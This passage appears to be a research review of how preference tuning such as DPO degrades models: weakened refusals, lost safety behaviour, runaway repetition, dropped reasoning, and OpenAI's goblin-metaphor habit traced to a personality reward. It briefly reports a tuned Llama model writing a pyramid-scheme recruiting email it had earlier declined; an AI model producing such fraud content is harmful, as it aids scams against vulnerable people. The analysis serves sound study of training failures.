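The basic score also depends on length. Suppose that two answers have the same average embedding, with a squared length of 1. If the chosen answer has 100 tokens and the rejected one 200, the score is 20,000 − 10,000 = 10,000. Swap the lengths and it becomes 20,000 − 40,000 = −20,000. Some of the score's success on UltraFeedback may therefore reflect length. For the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues replaced the sums with averages:

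$$\overline{\mathrm{CHES}} = \bar h_w \cdot \bar h_l - \lVert \bar h_w \rVert^2$$

This version gives zero in both examples.

### Trained to refuse, refusing less

The refusal experiment used Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most harmful requests. The training set contained about 370 requests from SORRY-Bench, a safety test. Each model wrote two answers to every request, and a judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not. A refusal ranked above a non-refusal, and a reward model chose between the answers when both had the same label. In more than 70 per cent of the pairs, both answers were refusals.

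DPO made one pass through these pairs, or about a dozen updates. On the training requests, Gemma's refusal rate fell from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent and Llama's from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent. The rates fell by similar amounts on held-out requests from the same test, so this failure can occur without a change of domain. In one example, Llama had twice declined to write an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme. After DPO, it wrote a warm email inviting them to join an "exclusive healthcare community".

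Razin and colleagues attribute the drop in refusals to training pairs whose two answers are similar. The refusal rate fell when they trained only on pairs of two refusals, and also when they trained only on pairs of two compliant answers, so similar pairs seem to weaken refusals whichever kind of answer they contain. The second result counts against the idea that probability moves to answers with the opposite meaning, because a model trained on two compliant answers should then have refused more.

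They also tried three remedies. The first added an SFT term to the loss. The second used "gold" pairs, in which people had labelled one answer as a refusal and the other as compliance. The third kept only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores, or about 18 pairs. The table shows the average change in the log-probability of the chosen answers.

| Training | Gemma | Llama | Refusal rate |
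|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on the original pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | fell sharply |
| DPO with an SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 | did not fall |
| DPO on the gold pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | did not fall |
| DPO on the filtered pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 | rose more than with the SFT term |

With filtering, the chosen answers still lost a lot of probability, but the models refused more. Filtering didn't stop displacement, but it probably changed where the probability went. The filter favours pairs that contrast a refusal with a compliant answer. Training on these pairs lowers the probability of compliant answers, so other refusals can become more likely.

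The gold-pair result also qualifies the earlier finding that on-policy pairs work best. The gold answers came from many other models, while the harmful original pairs were the models' own. For refusals, the contrast within a pair seems to matter more than which model wrote it.

The comparison had no random subset of about 18 pairs, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from choosing the right pairs and how much from using fewer. For the original pairs, Razin and colleagues chose the largest learning rate that still lowered the loss, 50 times the rate in the one-word experiment, so a lower rate might do less damage. They don't claim that displacement is always harmful, and they point out that DPO has often improved models.

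### Tests on other models and data

*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* tracked ten chosen answers while training Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct on UltraFeedback. Under DPO, all ten steadily lost probability. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) used a length-normalised form of DPO with an SFT term, and the chosen answers largely kept their probability. This agrees with the results above, but the study had no comparison run without the SFT term.

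Filtering by CHES has worked less well outside safety data. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026) tested it on UltraFeedback. Plain DPO had a length-adjusted win rate of 9.37 per cent, compared with 8.13 per cent when the filter kept 90 per cent of the pairs and 6.16 per cent when it kept half. In general conversation, a model may learn useful distinctions from pairs of similar answers, which the filter removes.

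None of these three studies repeated the refusal experiment, which used models released in 2024. The safety test of Karouzos and colleagues covers a newer model, OLMo-3-7B, but has a different design.

### From cybercrime to violence

Karouzos and colleagues trained Llama and OLMo on 12,300 pairs of answers to cybercrime requests and tested the models on requests about violence and physical harm. They made four passes through the data instead of one. Their safety score is the share of answers that OpenAI's moderation system does not flag as harmful.

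SFT on the cybercrime data left the violence score at about 39 to 42 per cent. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that learning to refuse cybercrime requests doesn't transfer to violence. But the models had hardly learned to handle cybercrime requests safely either. After this training they scored about 46 per cent or lower on cybercrime, up from 38.40 for the pretrained Llama and 35.94 for the pretrained OLMo. Even SFT on the violence data left Llama's violence score at 40.7.

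The data is a more likely cause than the change of topic. Labellers picked the safer of two answers, but that answer could still be harmful, and SFT would train the model to imitate it.

KTO provides better evidence on transfer. When Karouzos and colleagues applied it directly to the pretrained models, again using cybercrime data, the violence score rose from 32.90 to 70.50 in Llama and from 48.22 to 76.49 in OLMo. Safer behaviour can therefore carry over from cybercrime to violence. However, Llama scored only 35.50 on violence when SFT on cybercrime data came before KTO.

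### Safety that DPO removed

OLMo's failure was different because the model had clearly learned to give safe answers before it lost that behaviour. Each pseudo-labelled pair contained the dataset's original answer to a violence request and the teacher's reply, which declined to help with harm and offered safe alternatives.

| Training of OLMo-3-7B | Cybercrime score | Violence score |
|---|---|---|
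| None (pretrained model) | 35.94 | 48.22 |
| Pseudo-labelled SFT | 99.78 | 95.64 |
| Pseudo-labelled SFT → DPO | 74.52 | 63.14 |
| Pseudo-labelled SFT → KTO | 99.78 | 95.77 |
| Pseudo-labelled SFT → ORPO | 99.41 | 96.30 |
| Pseudo-labelled SFT → GRPO | 99.78 | 96.04 |

The moderation system flagged about 1 in 450 answers to cybercrime requests after SFT, and about 1 in 4 after DPO on the same kind of data. Llama did not show this drop in safety. Its scores after pseudo-labelled DPO stayed above 99 on cybercrime and above 95 on violence.

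Karouzos and colleagues suggest that DPO's comparison of chosen and rejected answers can overwrite safe behaviour learned in SFT. Displacement is a possible mechanism, but they report no answer probabilities, so readers can't check whether probability shifted from the teacher's replies to harmful ones.

Other evidence is mixed. ORPO's high scores fit the displacement account, because ORPO has an SFT term and such a term protected refusals in Razin and colleagues' experiment. But if the original answers were mostly harmful, most pairs contrasted a safe reply with an unsafe one, much like the gold pairs that caused no loss of refusals. An account based on similarity between the two answers in a pair would then predict little damage.

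Another possible explanation is the learning rate. The later version of the paper lists a rate for DPO 12.5 times KTO's, so KTO may have preserved OLMo's safety because it changed the model less. This can't explain ORPO's result, since ORPO had the same rate as DPO. Measuring the probability of the teacher's replies before and after DPO, over several runs, would be a direct test.

The PPO runs on OLMo may not have started from the fine-tuned weights. After PPO, the violence score was 11.9 to 12.9 points higher than the cybercrime score, whatever SFT data came before. The difference was similar in the pretrained model (12.28 points), but after pseudo-labelled SFT and before PPO, the cybercrime score was 4.14 points higher. The other explanation is that PPO erased the effects of every kind of SFT almost equally. The DPO run could have a similar error, although its scores don't resemble the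 pretrained model's.

### Unflagged answers and refusals

Karouzos and colleagues describe high safety scores as near-perfect refusal rates, but an answer can avoid being flagged as harmful without being a refusal. It may be empty, incoherent or off-topic. Suppose a model responds to 100 prompts with 40 refusals, 35 harmful answers and 25 garbled ones, for a safety score of 65 per cent. If training turns 25 of the harmful answers into garbled text, the score rises to 90 per cent while the refusal rate stays at 40 per cent. A refusal rate has the opposite weakness, because it counts garbled text as a failure to refuse.

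The test also cut answers off after 128 tokens, so a harmful reply with a long, harmless opening could pass. Incoherent or truncated answers would normally raise the score, so these weaknesses cast more doubt on the scores above 95 than on the drop after DPO. Karouzos and colleagues didn't test whether the safest models also refused harmless requests.

Other papers also test whether models refuse harmless prompts. *DOG-DPO* (2026) tests models on 250 safe prompts from XSTest, because a model that refuses everything would also look safer under attack. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) reports refusal rates for both harmful and harmless prompts, before and after preference tuning.

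Changing the judge can also change the measured level of safety. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) used two model judges to label the same answers. The judges agreed on whether an answer was a refusal in 97.9 per cent of cases for Gemini and 99.3 per cent for DeepSeek. Their chance-corrected agreement on whether an answer was unsafe compliance was only 0.471 and 0.213, respectively. In a pilot, replacing one judge with the other raised the measured rate of unsafe compliance for the same Gemini model from 6.4 to 17.4 per cent.

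## Answers that do not end and answers that lose their reasoning

Preference tuning can also damage the form of an answer. A model may give the right answer and then keep writing, or it may leave out the requested reasoning.

### Therapy dialogues that run on

In *TD-DPO*, Lai, Lai and colleagues (2026) trained models to play the therapist in Chinese-language sessions of applied behaviour analysis with autistic children. In this therapy, the therapist must not accept or praise a wrong answer. If a child says that apples are blue, the therapist repeats or simplifies the question. Language models tend to agree with the child instead, which is known as sycophancy.

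The researchers fine-tuned three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on 7,935 real and synthetic dialogues, then preference-tuned them on 912 pairs of answers. For each pair, GPT-4.1 invented a wrong or evasive reply from the child, and a fine-tuned model answered it. GPT-4.1 then edited that answer as little as possible to make it good if it was bad, or bad if it was good. The chosen answers averaged 16 characters and the rejected ones 13.

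The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B on 182 test cases. SimPO averages log-probabilities over an answer's tokens, CPO adds an SFT term, and OTPO gives more weight to tokens with similar meanings in the two answers. The repetition rate is the share of four-item sequences that repeat an earlier one.

| Training | Not sycophantic (%) | Mean tokens | 30 tokens or more (%) | Repetition rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
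| SFT | 58.24 | 9.54 | 2.20 | 0.98 |
| SFT → DPO | 86.81 | 17.76 | 10.44 | 4.13 |
| SFT → SimPO | 77.47 | 7.94 | 1.10 | 0.36 |
| SFT → CPO | 80.77 | 8.76 | 1.65 | 0.26 |
| SFT → OTPO | 90.10 | 15.95 | 9.89 | 1.93 |
| SFT → TD-DPO | 92.31 | 7.75 | 0.55 | 0.33 |

DPO had the intended effect on sycophancy, and a human expert's verdicts were close to those of GPT-4.1, the judge in the table. But 19 of the 182 answers after DPO had 30 tokens or more, compared with 4 after SFT. If the other answers averaged 9 tokens, these 19 averaged about 93, so a few very long answers account for most of the increase in mean length.

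In one test case, the child claims that excavators have wings. The SFT model agrees and asks a follow-up question. The DPO model corrects the child, then asks "What type of machine is it?" many times. The TD-DPO model corrects the child and stops.

The problem also appeared in ordinary therapy dialogues, which the model had learned to handle during SFT. On 1,989 turns from real sessions, the share of answers with 30 tokens or more rose from 2.4 per cent after SFT to 13.5 per cent after DPO.

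### How a low stopping probability leads to repetition

Lai and colleagues gave each model the reference answer and measured the probability of the end-of-sequence token immediately after it. The DPO model assigned this token a much lower probability than the SFT model did, while the TD-DPO model stayed close to SFT. They then let the models continue for 16 more tokens. The DPO model's stopping probability remained lower, and in more cases it never rose above 0.3.

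Suppose a model has the same probability $p$ of stopping at the end of each sentence. The chance that it continues past $n$ sentences is $(1-p)^n$, and its average answer is $1/p$ sentences long. With $p = 0.9$, the average is 1.1 sentences, and one answer in 1,000 continues past three sentences. With $p = 0.2$, the average is five sentences, and 11 per cent of answers continue past ten.

This calculation assumes random sampling. At temperature 0, the model stops only when the end-of-sequence token is the most probable. If that token has a probability of 0.9, the model stops at the first end point, but at 0.2 it continues as long as another token is more probable.

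Once the answer is complete, the model has little new to add, and its own recent text strongly influences what it writes next. *Jais 3* (2026), a technical report on a family of Arabic-centred models, describes similar "doom loops" in reasoning models. It cites Liquid AI, another developer, which attributes them to three interacting causes: training has made tokens such as "Wait" too likely, a recently written sequence is more likely to recur, and a low temperature removes the randomness that could break the cycle.

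In the therapy study, low stopping probabilities and repetition occur together. This doesn't prove that one causes the other, since a low stopping probability after the reference answer could also mean that the model favours a slightly longer answer.

### Drift on shared tokens

The chosen and rejected answers in these pairs have much of their text in common. To see how training affected that text, Lai and colleagues calculated the drift of each token in the reference answer:

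$$\Delta_t = \log \pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

If a token's probability falls from 0.8 to 0.6, its drift is about 0.29. DPO and TD-DPO had similar drift on the tokens that differed between the two answers, but DPO had more drift on the tokens the answers shared.

TD-DPO changes only the rejected answer's part of the DPO loss. It finds the longest stretch of text common to both answers, repeats the search on either side of it, and marks everything left over as different. It then replaces the rejected answer's log-probability with a weighted sum:

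$$\log \pi^{\text{weighted}}(y_l \mid x) = \sum_t w_t \log \pi(y_{l,t} \mid x, y_{l,<t}), \qquad w_t = \begin{cases} 2 & \text{different} \\ 0.5 & \text{shared} \end{cases}$$

Lai and colleagues attribute the benefit to weaker updates on text unrelated to the preference. The formula suggests that TD-DPO also makes an opening shared by both answers more probable, much as a small SFT term would. DPO adds the log-probabilities of the shared words for the chosen answer and subtracts the same amount for the rejected one, so they cancel. TD-DPO subtracts only half, and the remaining half raises the probability of the opening. Words that the answers share after they first differ have different contexts, so their log-probabilities cancel only approximately in DPO.

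Variants of the method allow a rough check. The table shows the weights on shared tokens in each answer.

| Variant | Chosen | Rejected | Mean tokens | Repetition rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD-DPO | 1 | 0.5 | 7.75 | 0.33 |
| Shared tokens ignored | 0 | 0 | 9.32 | 0.45 |
| Both answers reweighted | 0.5 | 0.5 | 11.00 | 1.41 |
| DPO | 1 | 1 | 17.76 | 4.13 |
| Only the chosen answer reweighted | 0.5 | 1 | 17.16 | 5.28 |

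In the three variants that weight the chosen and rejected answers equally, repetition rises with the weight, which supports the explanation by Lai and colleagues. The other two variants fit the second effect, because repetition is lowest when the chosen answer has the larger weight and highest when the rejected answer does. Ignoring shared tokens nearly eliminated repetition, but 87.91 per cent of answers were free of sycophancy, compared with 92.31 per cent for TD-DPO.

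SimPO and CPO also kept answers short without token weights, although they removed less sycophancy. All the tests were offline. In the longest, GPT-4o played the child for 20 turns, and three clinicians gave TD-DPO the best overall score among the models.

### Length growth under DPO

Two years earlier, researchers had noticed that models gave longer answers after DPO. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia 2.8B on Reddit summaries and on general conversations. The chosen answers were only slightly longer than the rejected ones, at 37.9 tokens against 35.2 for summaries and 79.6 against 75.7 for conversations. But the DPO models wrote answers about twice as long on average. On conversations, most of this growth happened in the first tenth of a pass through the data.

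In this failure, the unfamiliar input was the model's own output. The implicit reward had little or no correlation with length for answers in the preference data, but length explained 30 to 46 per cent of the variance in that reward for answers the DPO models wrote.

Park and colleagues subtracted a penalty of $\alpha$ per token from the reward and repeated the DPO derivation. With $m$ as the usual margin between the two implicit rewards, the loss for one pair becomes

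$$-\log \sigma\big(m + \alpha\,|y_w| - \alpha\,|y_l|\big)$$

where $|y|$ is an answer's length in tokens. Suppose that $\alpha = 0.01$ and the chosen answer is 100 tokens longer. The loss then starts from a margin of 1 instead of 0, which cuts the initial gradient by almost half. A pair whose chosen answer is shorter gets a larger gradient. Compared with ordinary DPO models that wrote answers of similar length, the penalised models had win rates close to 20 per cent higher on conversations and 15 per cent higher on summaries, with GPT-4 as the judge.

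Later work looked for the cause in the loss function. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that DPO is inherently sensitive to length, and reports a variant whose outputs are 10 to 40 per cent shorter. *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025) plotted the loss of 1,000 pairs and found that it was larger when the chosen answer was the longer one. Training therefore concentrates on those pairs and makes the model wordier.

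### Answers without their reasoning

DPO can also shorten answers. In *Style-Debiased DPO*, Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026) wanted to teach Llama-3-8B-Instruct new facts. They first ran continued pretraining, which is further next-token training, on 449 million tokens of synthetic text about 265 articles and stories. The model's accuracy on a multiple-choice test about those articles and stories, answered from memory, rose from 41.24 to 56.21 per cent. But it usually gave only the letter of its answer, even though the prompt asked for reasoning first.

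The next stage was preference tuning on other questions about the same texts. The chosen answer was a correct one with brief reasoning, and the rejected answer was the model's own attempt. On multiple-choice questions, the chosen answers averaged 61 words and the rejected ones 135. A judge model rated about two thirds of the rejected answers factually correct. Much of the DPO training therefore suppressed long, correct explanations.

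The next table describes the outputs on the test. Accuracy counts only answers in the required format.

| Training after continued pretraining | Mean words | Median words | Valid format (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 11 | 95.4 | 56.21 |
| DPO, learning rate 0.0000005 | 15 | 5 | 97.1 | 54.64 |
| DPO, learning rate 0.000001 | 223 | 35 | 63.9 | 47.01 |
| KTO | 2 | 2 | 100.0 | 54.47 |
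| SamPO | 2 | 2 | 99.6 | 57.32 |
| Style-debiased DPO, half the data | 200 | 140 | 93.1 | 59.17 |
| Style-debiased DPO, all the data | 382 | 150 | 93.4 | 57.98 |

DPO shortened the answers only at the lower learning rate. At the higher rate it made them much longer, and more than a third no longer had a valid format. SamPO, which calculates the reward from the same number of tokens in both answers, removed the effect of length on the reward, but its answers contained no reasoning.

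Style-debiased DPO trains normally on pairs whose rejected answer is wrong. When the rejected answer is correct, it reverses the pair, so that training favours the model's own answer. If $p$ is the share of pairs with a wrong rejected answer, each reversed pair gets the weight

$$w = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

With 60 pairs, of which 20 have a wrong rejected answer, $p$ is one third and $w$ is 0.5. The 20 normal pairs push the style one way with a total weight of 20, and the 40 reversed pairs, each with weight $w$, push it the other way with the same total. Only the factual differences should then affect training. The two pushes cancel exactly only at the start of training, and only if the difference in style is the same in every pair.

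The model's reasoning returned after style-debiased DPO. Asked why a character named Baxter couldn't use his bathroom, the model had answered "It was out of order" in all eight attempts, both before and after ordinary DPO. After the style-debiased version, it cited the story's locked door and chose the right answer every time. Yamamoto and Kawahara warn that the model also produces coherent but wrong versions of a story with equal confidence.

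The gain in accuracy is less certain, because the 59.17 per cent figure comes from the best checkpoint of one run. Over three runs on all the data, accuracy averaged 56.83 per cent, only 0.6 points above the model's accuracy before preference tuning.

The results were stronger on AToKE, a test of facts that change over time, such as a footballer's successive clubs. The share of correct answers fell from 88.5 to 73.8 per cent with ordinary DPO and rose to 98.2 per cent with the style-debiased version. Ordinary DPO also lowered accuracy on Qwen3-8B and Gemma4-E2B, while the style-debiased version raised it. Each result on this test comes from a single run.

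### A second failure to stop

Every chosen answer in the multiple-choice format ends with its letter and the end-of-sequence token, so training on the reversed pairs taught the model not to stop there. In preliminary runs, it repeated one sentence until it reached the length limit. Most of these loops disappeared when Yamamoto and Kawahara left the end-of-sequence token out of the loss. Because they changed how training treated that one token, their result is better evidence that the token can cause repetition than the correlation in the therapy study.

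Some answers still looped. The share of answers that ran to the length limit rose from 2.8 per cent halfway through training to 14.0 per cent at the end. In these runaway answers, the model usually gave its choice near the beginning and then failed to stop. One answer repeated a sentence 23 times. Of the runaway answers with a valid format, 44.5 per cent were correct, compared with 60.0 per cent of the others.

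The high score on AToKE includes many excessively long answers. Of all the answers, 18.4 per cent exceeded 1,000 words, and the judge marked 98.8 per cent of these as correct because they contained the expected fact. One answer repeated a line about a Hungarian footballer 113 times.

Developers can also use preference tuning to reduce repetition. *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* (2025) reports that DPO with repetitive outputs as the rejected answers worked for all three kinds of repetition in its system. *Jais 3* applies the idea to a single token. The token that starts a loop is the rejected choice, the model's other plausible tokens at that point are the chosen ones, and an added constraint keeps the remaining tokens' scores close to their old values.

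### Losses by training stage

Yamamoto and Kawahara also checked whether their model had lost earlier abilities, using six standard tests, including GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table shows the model's scores converted to percentages.

| Stage | Article model, six-test average | Article model, GSM8K | AToKE model, six-test average | AToKE model, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before continued pretraining | 65.8 | 75.6 | 68.2 | 77.3 |
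| After continued pretraining | 59.5 | 53.1 | 61.0 | 51.8 |
| After style-debiased DPO | 58.7 | 51.1 | 59.7 | 47.4 |

The article model lost 7.1 percentage points in total, 6.3 from continued pretraining and 0.8 from preference tuning. The paper reports the total as 0.071 on a scale from 0 to 1 but gives its measurement error, 0.5, in percentage points. Continued pretraining also caused most of the loss by the figures in an appendix, which gives losses of 1.4 to 1.6 points for full preference runs, though the appendix's starting average doesn't match the main results.

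Mathematics scores fell more than the averages did, including a drop of 4.4 points during the AToKE model's preference stage. About half of the article model's preference training used general conversation data to protect earlier abilities, so training on a narrow domain alone may cause larger losses.

### Measuring the form of answers

A repetition rate is easy to calculate:

$$R_4 = 1 - \frac{\text{number of different four-word sequences}}{\text{total number of four-word sequences}}$$

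"What type of machine is it" contains three four-word sequences, all different, so its repetition rate is zero. Written five times in a row, it contains 27, of which only six are different, so the rate is 78 per cent. If Lai and colleagues averaged the rate over answers, about seven such loops among 182 answers would explain the whole rise from 0.98 to 4.13 per cent. The average can therefore be low even when some answers are completely broken, and the share of answers with a rate above a high threshold would be more informative.

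The share of answers cut off at the length limit also detects loops, but a tight limit cuts off good long answers too, and a generous one misses shorter loops. Counting the answers that a program can parse detects a missing letter or a broken data format, but KTO scored 100 per cent with two-word answers. These measures overlap little. On another sycophancy test, which used multiple-choice questions, SimPO had the lowest parse rate, at 87.7 per cent, although its therapy answers were short and unrepetitive. DPO reached 96.5 per cent.

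IFEval, a test that Google researchers published in 2023, covers more kinds of form. Its prompts contain instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words, a ban on commas or a required data format. Neither Lai and colleagues nor Yamamoto and Kawahara ran it. It would be useful after narrow preference tuning because it includes forms that the training data didn't cover. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on the Ling models, describes problems with formatting instructions during repeated rounds of DPO, so the concern extends beyond small experiments.

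In *TAB-PO*, Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied preference tuning of models that read a text and return labelled records in JSON, a data format that programs can read. They measured F1, which combines the share of returned items that are correct with the share of correct items that the model finds. On messages between patients and clinicians, DPO changed the F1 for main labels by between −5.1 and +3.4 points across six models. IPO reduced it from 79.1 to 12.8 in Llama-3.1-8B but hardly changed the same model's scores on a set of scientific texts, so the effect depends heavily on the data. A low F1 can result from wrong labels or from JSON that a program can't read, so a developer would also need to report the parse rate, which is the share of outputs that a program can read.

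## The goblin metaphors in OpenAI's GPT-5 models

From late 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures as metaphors in answers on unrelated subjects. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward meant for "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities.

The training used reinforcement learning with a reward signal, not DPO, so explanations based on pairs of chosen and rejected answers don't apply directly. The case is still relevant because OpenAI applied a preference only under a particular system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message), and the models' style also changed without that prompt.

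### Reports from users and staff

OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so staff began to check its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked them to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent.

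A rise of 175 per cent means the word appeared 2.75 times as often. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rate, so this could be a rise from 4 to 11 mentions per million answers or from 4 to 11 per thousand. Staff did not find the increase especially alarming at the time.

GPT-5.4 showed a larger increase in goblin metaphors, and GPT-5.5 used them too. According to The Indian Express's *OpenAI's 'goblin' problem*, people who used GPT-5.5 to run autonomous agents noticed that it kept calling software bugs gremlins and goblins. In late April 2026, OpenAI published the system prompt for Codex, its coding agent. Gizmodo's *'The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us'* describes an instruction, which appears twice in that prompt, never to mention goblins, raccoons, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. OpenAI published an explanation within days.

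### Two thirds of the mentions in one personality

The Nerdy system prompt asked for an enthusiastic, playful mentor who enjoys the strangeness of the world. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7 per cent of its "goblin" mentions. Dividing each share of mentions by the matching share of responses gives the relative rates:

$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5} \approx 78$$

Suppose that 100,000 responses contain 300 mentions of goblins. The 2,500 Nerdy responses then contain about 200 of them, or 8 per 100 responses, and the other 97,500 contain about 100, or 1 per 975 responses. The rate is about 78 times as high in Nerdy responses, and this ratio doesn't depend on the totals assumed.

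This concentration doesn't show that a reward was responsible. A request for playful language makes such metaphors more likely even without special training, and people who choose a nerdy personality may ask more often about fantasy games. OpenAI says that the prompt partly explains the quirk, but the company still had to explain why mentions grew from one model to the next and why a third of them came from responses without the Nerdy prompt. Some of that third must have been legitimate, for example in fairy tales.

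### The search for the reward

OpenAI used Codex to compare outputs that its models had written during reinforcement learning. For each task, it compared how the reward signals had scored outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" and outputs containing neither word. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it scored the outputs with these words higher in 76.2 per cent of the datasets in the audit.

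If the reward had no preference for creatures, we would expect it to favour them in about half of the datasets. OpenAI reports neither the number of datasets nor the size of the difference in scores. The smallest number of datasets that could give 76.2 per cent is 21, with 16 favouring creatures. If the datasets were independent, a reward with no preference would produce at least 16 of 21 about 1.3 per cent of the time. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation even if the audit was small.

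The comparison can't show that the reward favoured the words themselves, because answers that mention goblins are probably more playful throughout, and the reward may have responded to that. A cleaner test would replace "goblin" in an otherwise unchanged answer and score it again. *Not X, but When* (2026), a study of an overused Mandarin construction, tests both reward models and a model judge this way, using minimally edited answers.

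Either kind of preference could have spread the goblin metaphors. In GRPO, for example, every token of a high-scoring answer gets the same credit, including tokens that didn't contribute to the score. OpenAI doesn't say which algorithm it used.

The audit explained why mentions of creatures increased in Nerdy answers but not why they appeared elsewhere. OpenAI therefore tracked these mentions during training, both with and without the Nerdy prompt, and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases.

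Equal relative growth can hide a large difference in absolute numbers. If a word appears in 1 per cent of Nerdy answers and 0.01 per cent of others, a tenfold rise brings the rates to 10 and 0.1 per cent. A change in the model's shared weights could produce this pattern. Suppose that training adds the same amount $\delta$ to a word's score in every setting. By the softmax formula, its probability $p$ becomes

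$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{\delta}}{1-p+p\,e^{\delta}} \approx p\,e^{\delta} \quad \text{for small } p$$

With $\delta = 2.3$, a probability of 0.01 rises to about 0.09 and one of 0.0001 to about 0.001, both roughly tenfold increases. OpenAI doesn't offer this calculation, but it shows how a habit could spread everywhere and still look like a peculiarity of one personality.

OpenAI concludes that the wider habit came from the Nerdy training, but another reward that favoured whimsical language in all settings would have produced the same parallel growth. OpenAI could separate the two explanations by training two copies of a model that differ only in the Nerdy reward, but it reports no such experiment.

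Other evidence makes the transfer plausible. In a June 2026 post, OpenAI describes reinforcement learning that rewarded beneficial traits, such as truthfulness. The model also improved in areas the training had not covered, even when the training was limited to a single domain. *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026) reports a harmful case in which programs with several helper functions had earned high rewards early in training, and the model then wrote elaborate helpers even where the required function name no longer matched any function in the program.

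### From rewarded answers to later training data

OpenAI describes a loop that could carry the habit into later training:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a creature word.
3. The model uses the word more often in the answers it writes during training.
4. OpenAI uses some of those answers as examples for SFT.
5. The SFT stage makes the word still more probable.

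The fourth step could have carried the habit beyond the Nerdy setting. If OpenAI removed the Nerdy prompt when it reused the answers, the model would have learned to mention goblins without that prompt. OpenAI doesn't say whether it did. This resembles a student model copying its teacher's template, except that the teacher is an earlier version of the same model or an earlier model in its family.

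Faithful copying alone would not change how often the word "goblin" appears, so growth needs a step that selects for the word. In a simplified example, if the reward increases the rate by half in each round and the SFT data carries that increase into the next, the rate after five rounds is $1.5^5$, or about 7.6 times its original value.

OpenAI searched the SFT data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". This supports the idea of a loop in which rewarded outputs return as training data, but OpenAI doesn't report how many examples there were or what share came from earlier reinforcement learning. It says only that later training "can" spread a rewarded habit. There is therefore better evidence that the reward favoured these words, and that they appeared in the SFT data, than that the first led to the second.

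### The fixes and the return of the habit in GPT-5.5

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. If former Nerdy users then saw goblin mentions at the same rate as other users, we would expect total mentions to fall to about 34 per cent of their previous level, based on the shares above. Retiring the personality removed the setting in which the habit was strongest, but it did not change the model's weights.

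For later training, OpenAI removed the reward signal that favoured creatures and filtered out training data containing creature words. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before the company found the cause. GPT-5.5 launched without the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did after Nerdy was retired. This is the clearest sign that the habit no longer depended on the Nerdy prompt.

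OpenAI therefore added the instruction about creatures to Codex. It also published a command that lets users remove the instruction, which implies that the model still had the underlying tendency. An instruction is quick to add, but it helps only in products that include it.

Filtering by word can remove good examples and miss bad ones. The search of the SFT data also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as part of the habit, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate. A crude filter would remove useful answers about frogs and keep equally forced metaphors about anything not on its list, such as wizards. OpenAI doesn't report how often a model trained after the cleanup mentions goblins, so we can't judge how well the cleanup worked.

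### Checks from outside OpenAI

OpenAI is unlikely to have made up its explanation, because it is detailed and somewhat embarrassing to the company. But outside researchers cannot repeat the audit without access to OpenAI's rewards, training data and user traffic.

Outsiders confirmed the habit, but not its cause. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a post written before OpenAI's explanation, quotes a statement from Arena, a site where people compare models. Arena had plotted how often successive GPT models used words such as "goblin", "gremlin" and "troll", and its site had no instruction against mentioning creatures.

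*Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* also reports about an hour of failed attempts to make GPT models say "goblin" in simple one-message chats. These failures are weak evidence against the habit. If a goblin appears in one answer in 1,000, someone who tries 50 prompts has a 95 per cent chance of seeing none. Some of the attempts also used the Codex system prompt, which forbids the word.

The habit may also be older than the models OpenAI examined. The linguistics blog Ace Linguist (2026) reports goblins and gremlins in its author's chats from late March 2025, shortly after the release of GPT-4.5. The author suggests that the model picked up the words from Tumblr and Reddit, where people jokingly call themselves goblins. OpenAI also acknowledges that the pattern may have started before GPT-5.1. Reinforcement learning can only make a word more frequent if the model already writes it at least occasionally,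 so the Nerdy reward may better explain how the habit grew than how it began.

### A controlled test on small models

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) recreated part of the case with Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using SFT instead of reinforcement learning. Every training answer mentioned a goblin, and each training run used a single system prompt. They then measured how often the models mentioned goblins under that prompt and under others.

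Training under the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt kept the habit mostly confined to that prompt, where the goblin rate was 61.9 percentage points higher than the average under the other prompts. Training under "You are a helpful assistant" spread the habit much more widely. So a persona prompt alone doesn't make a style spread, at least in SFT.

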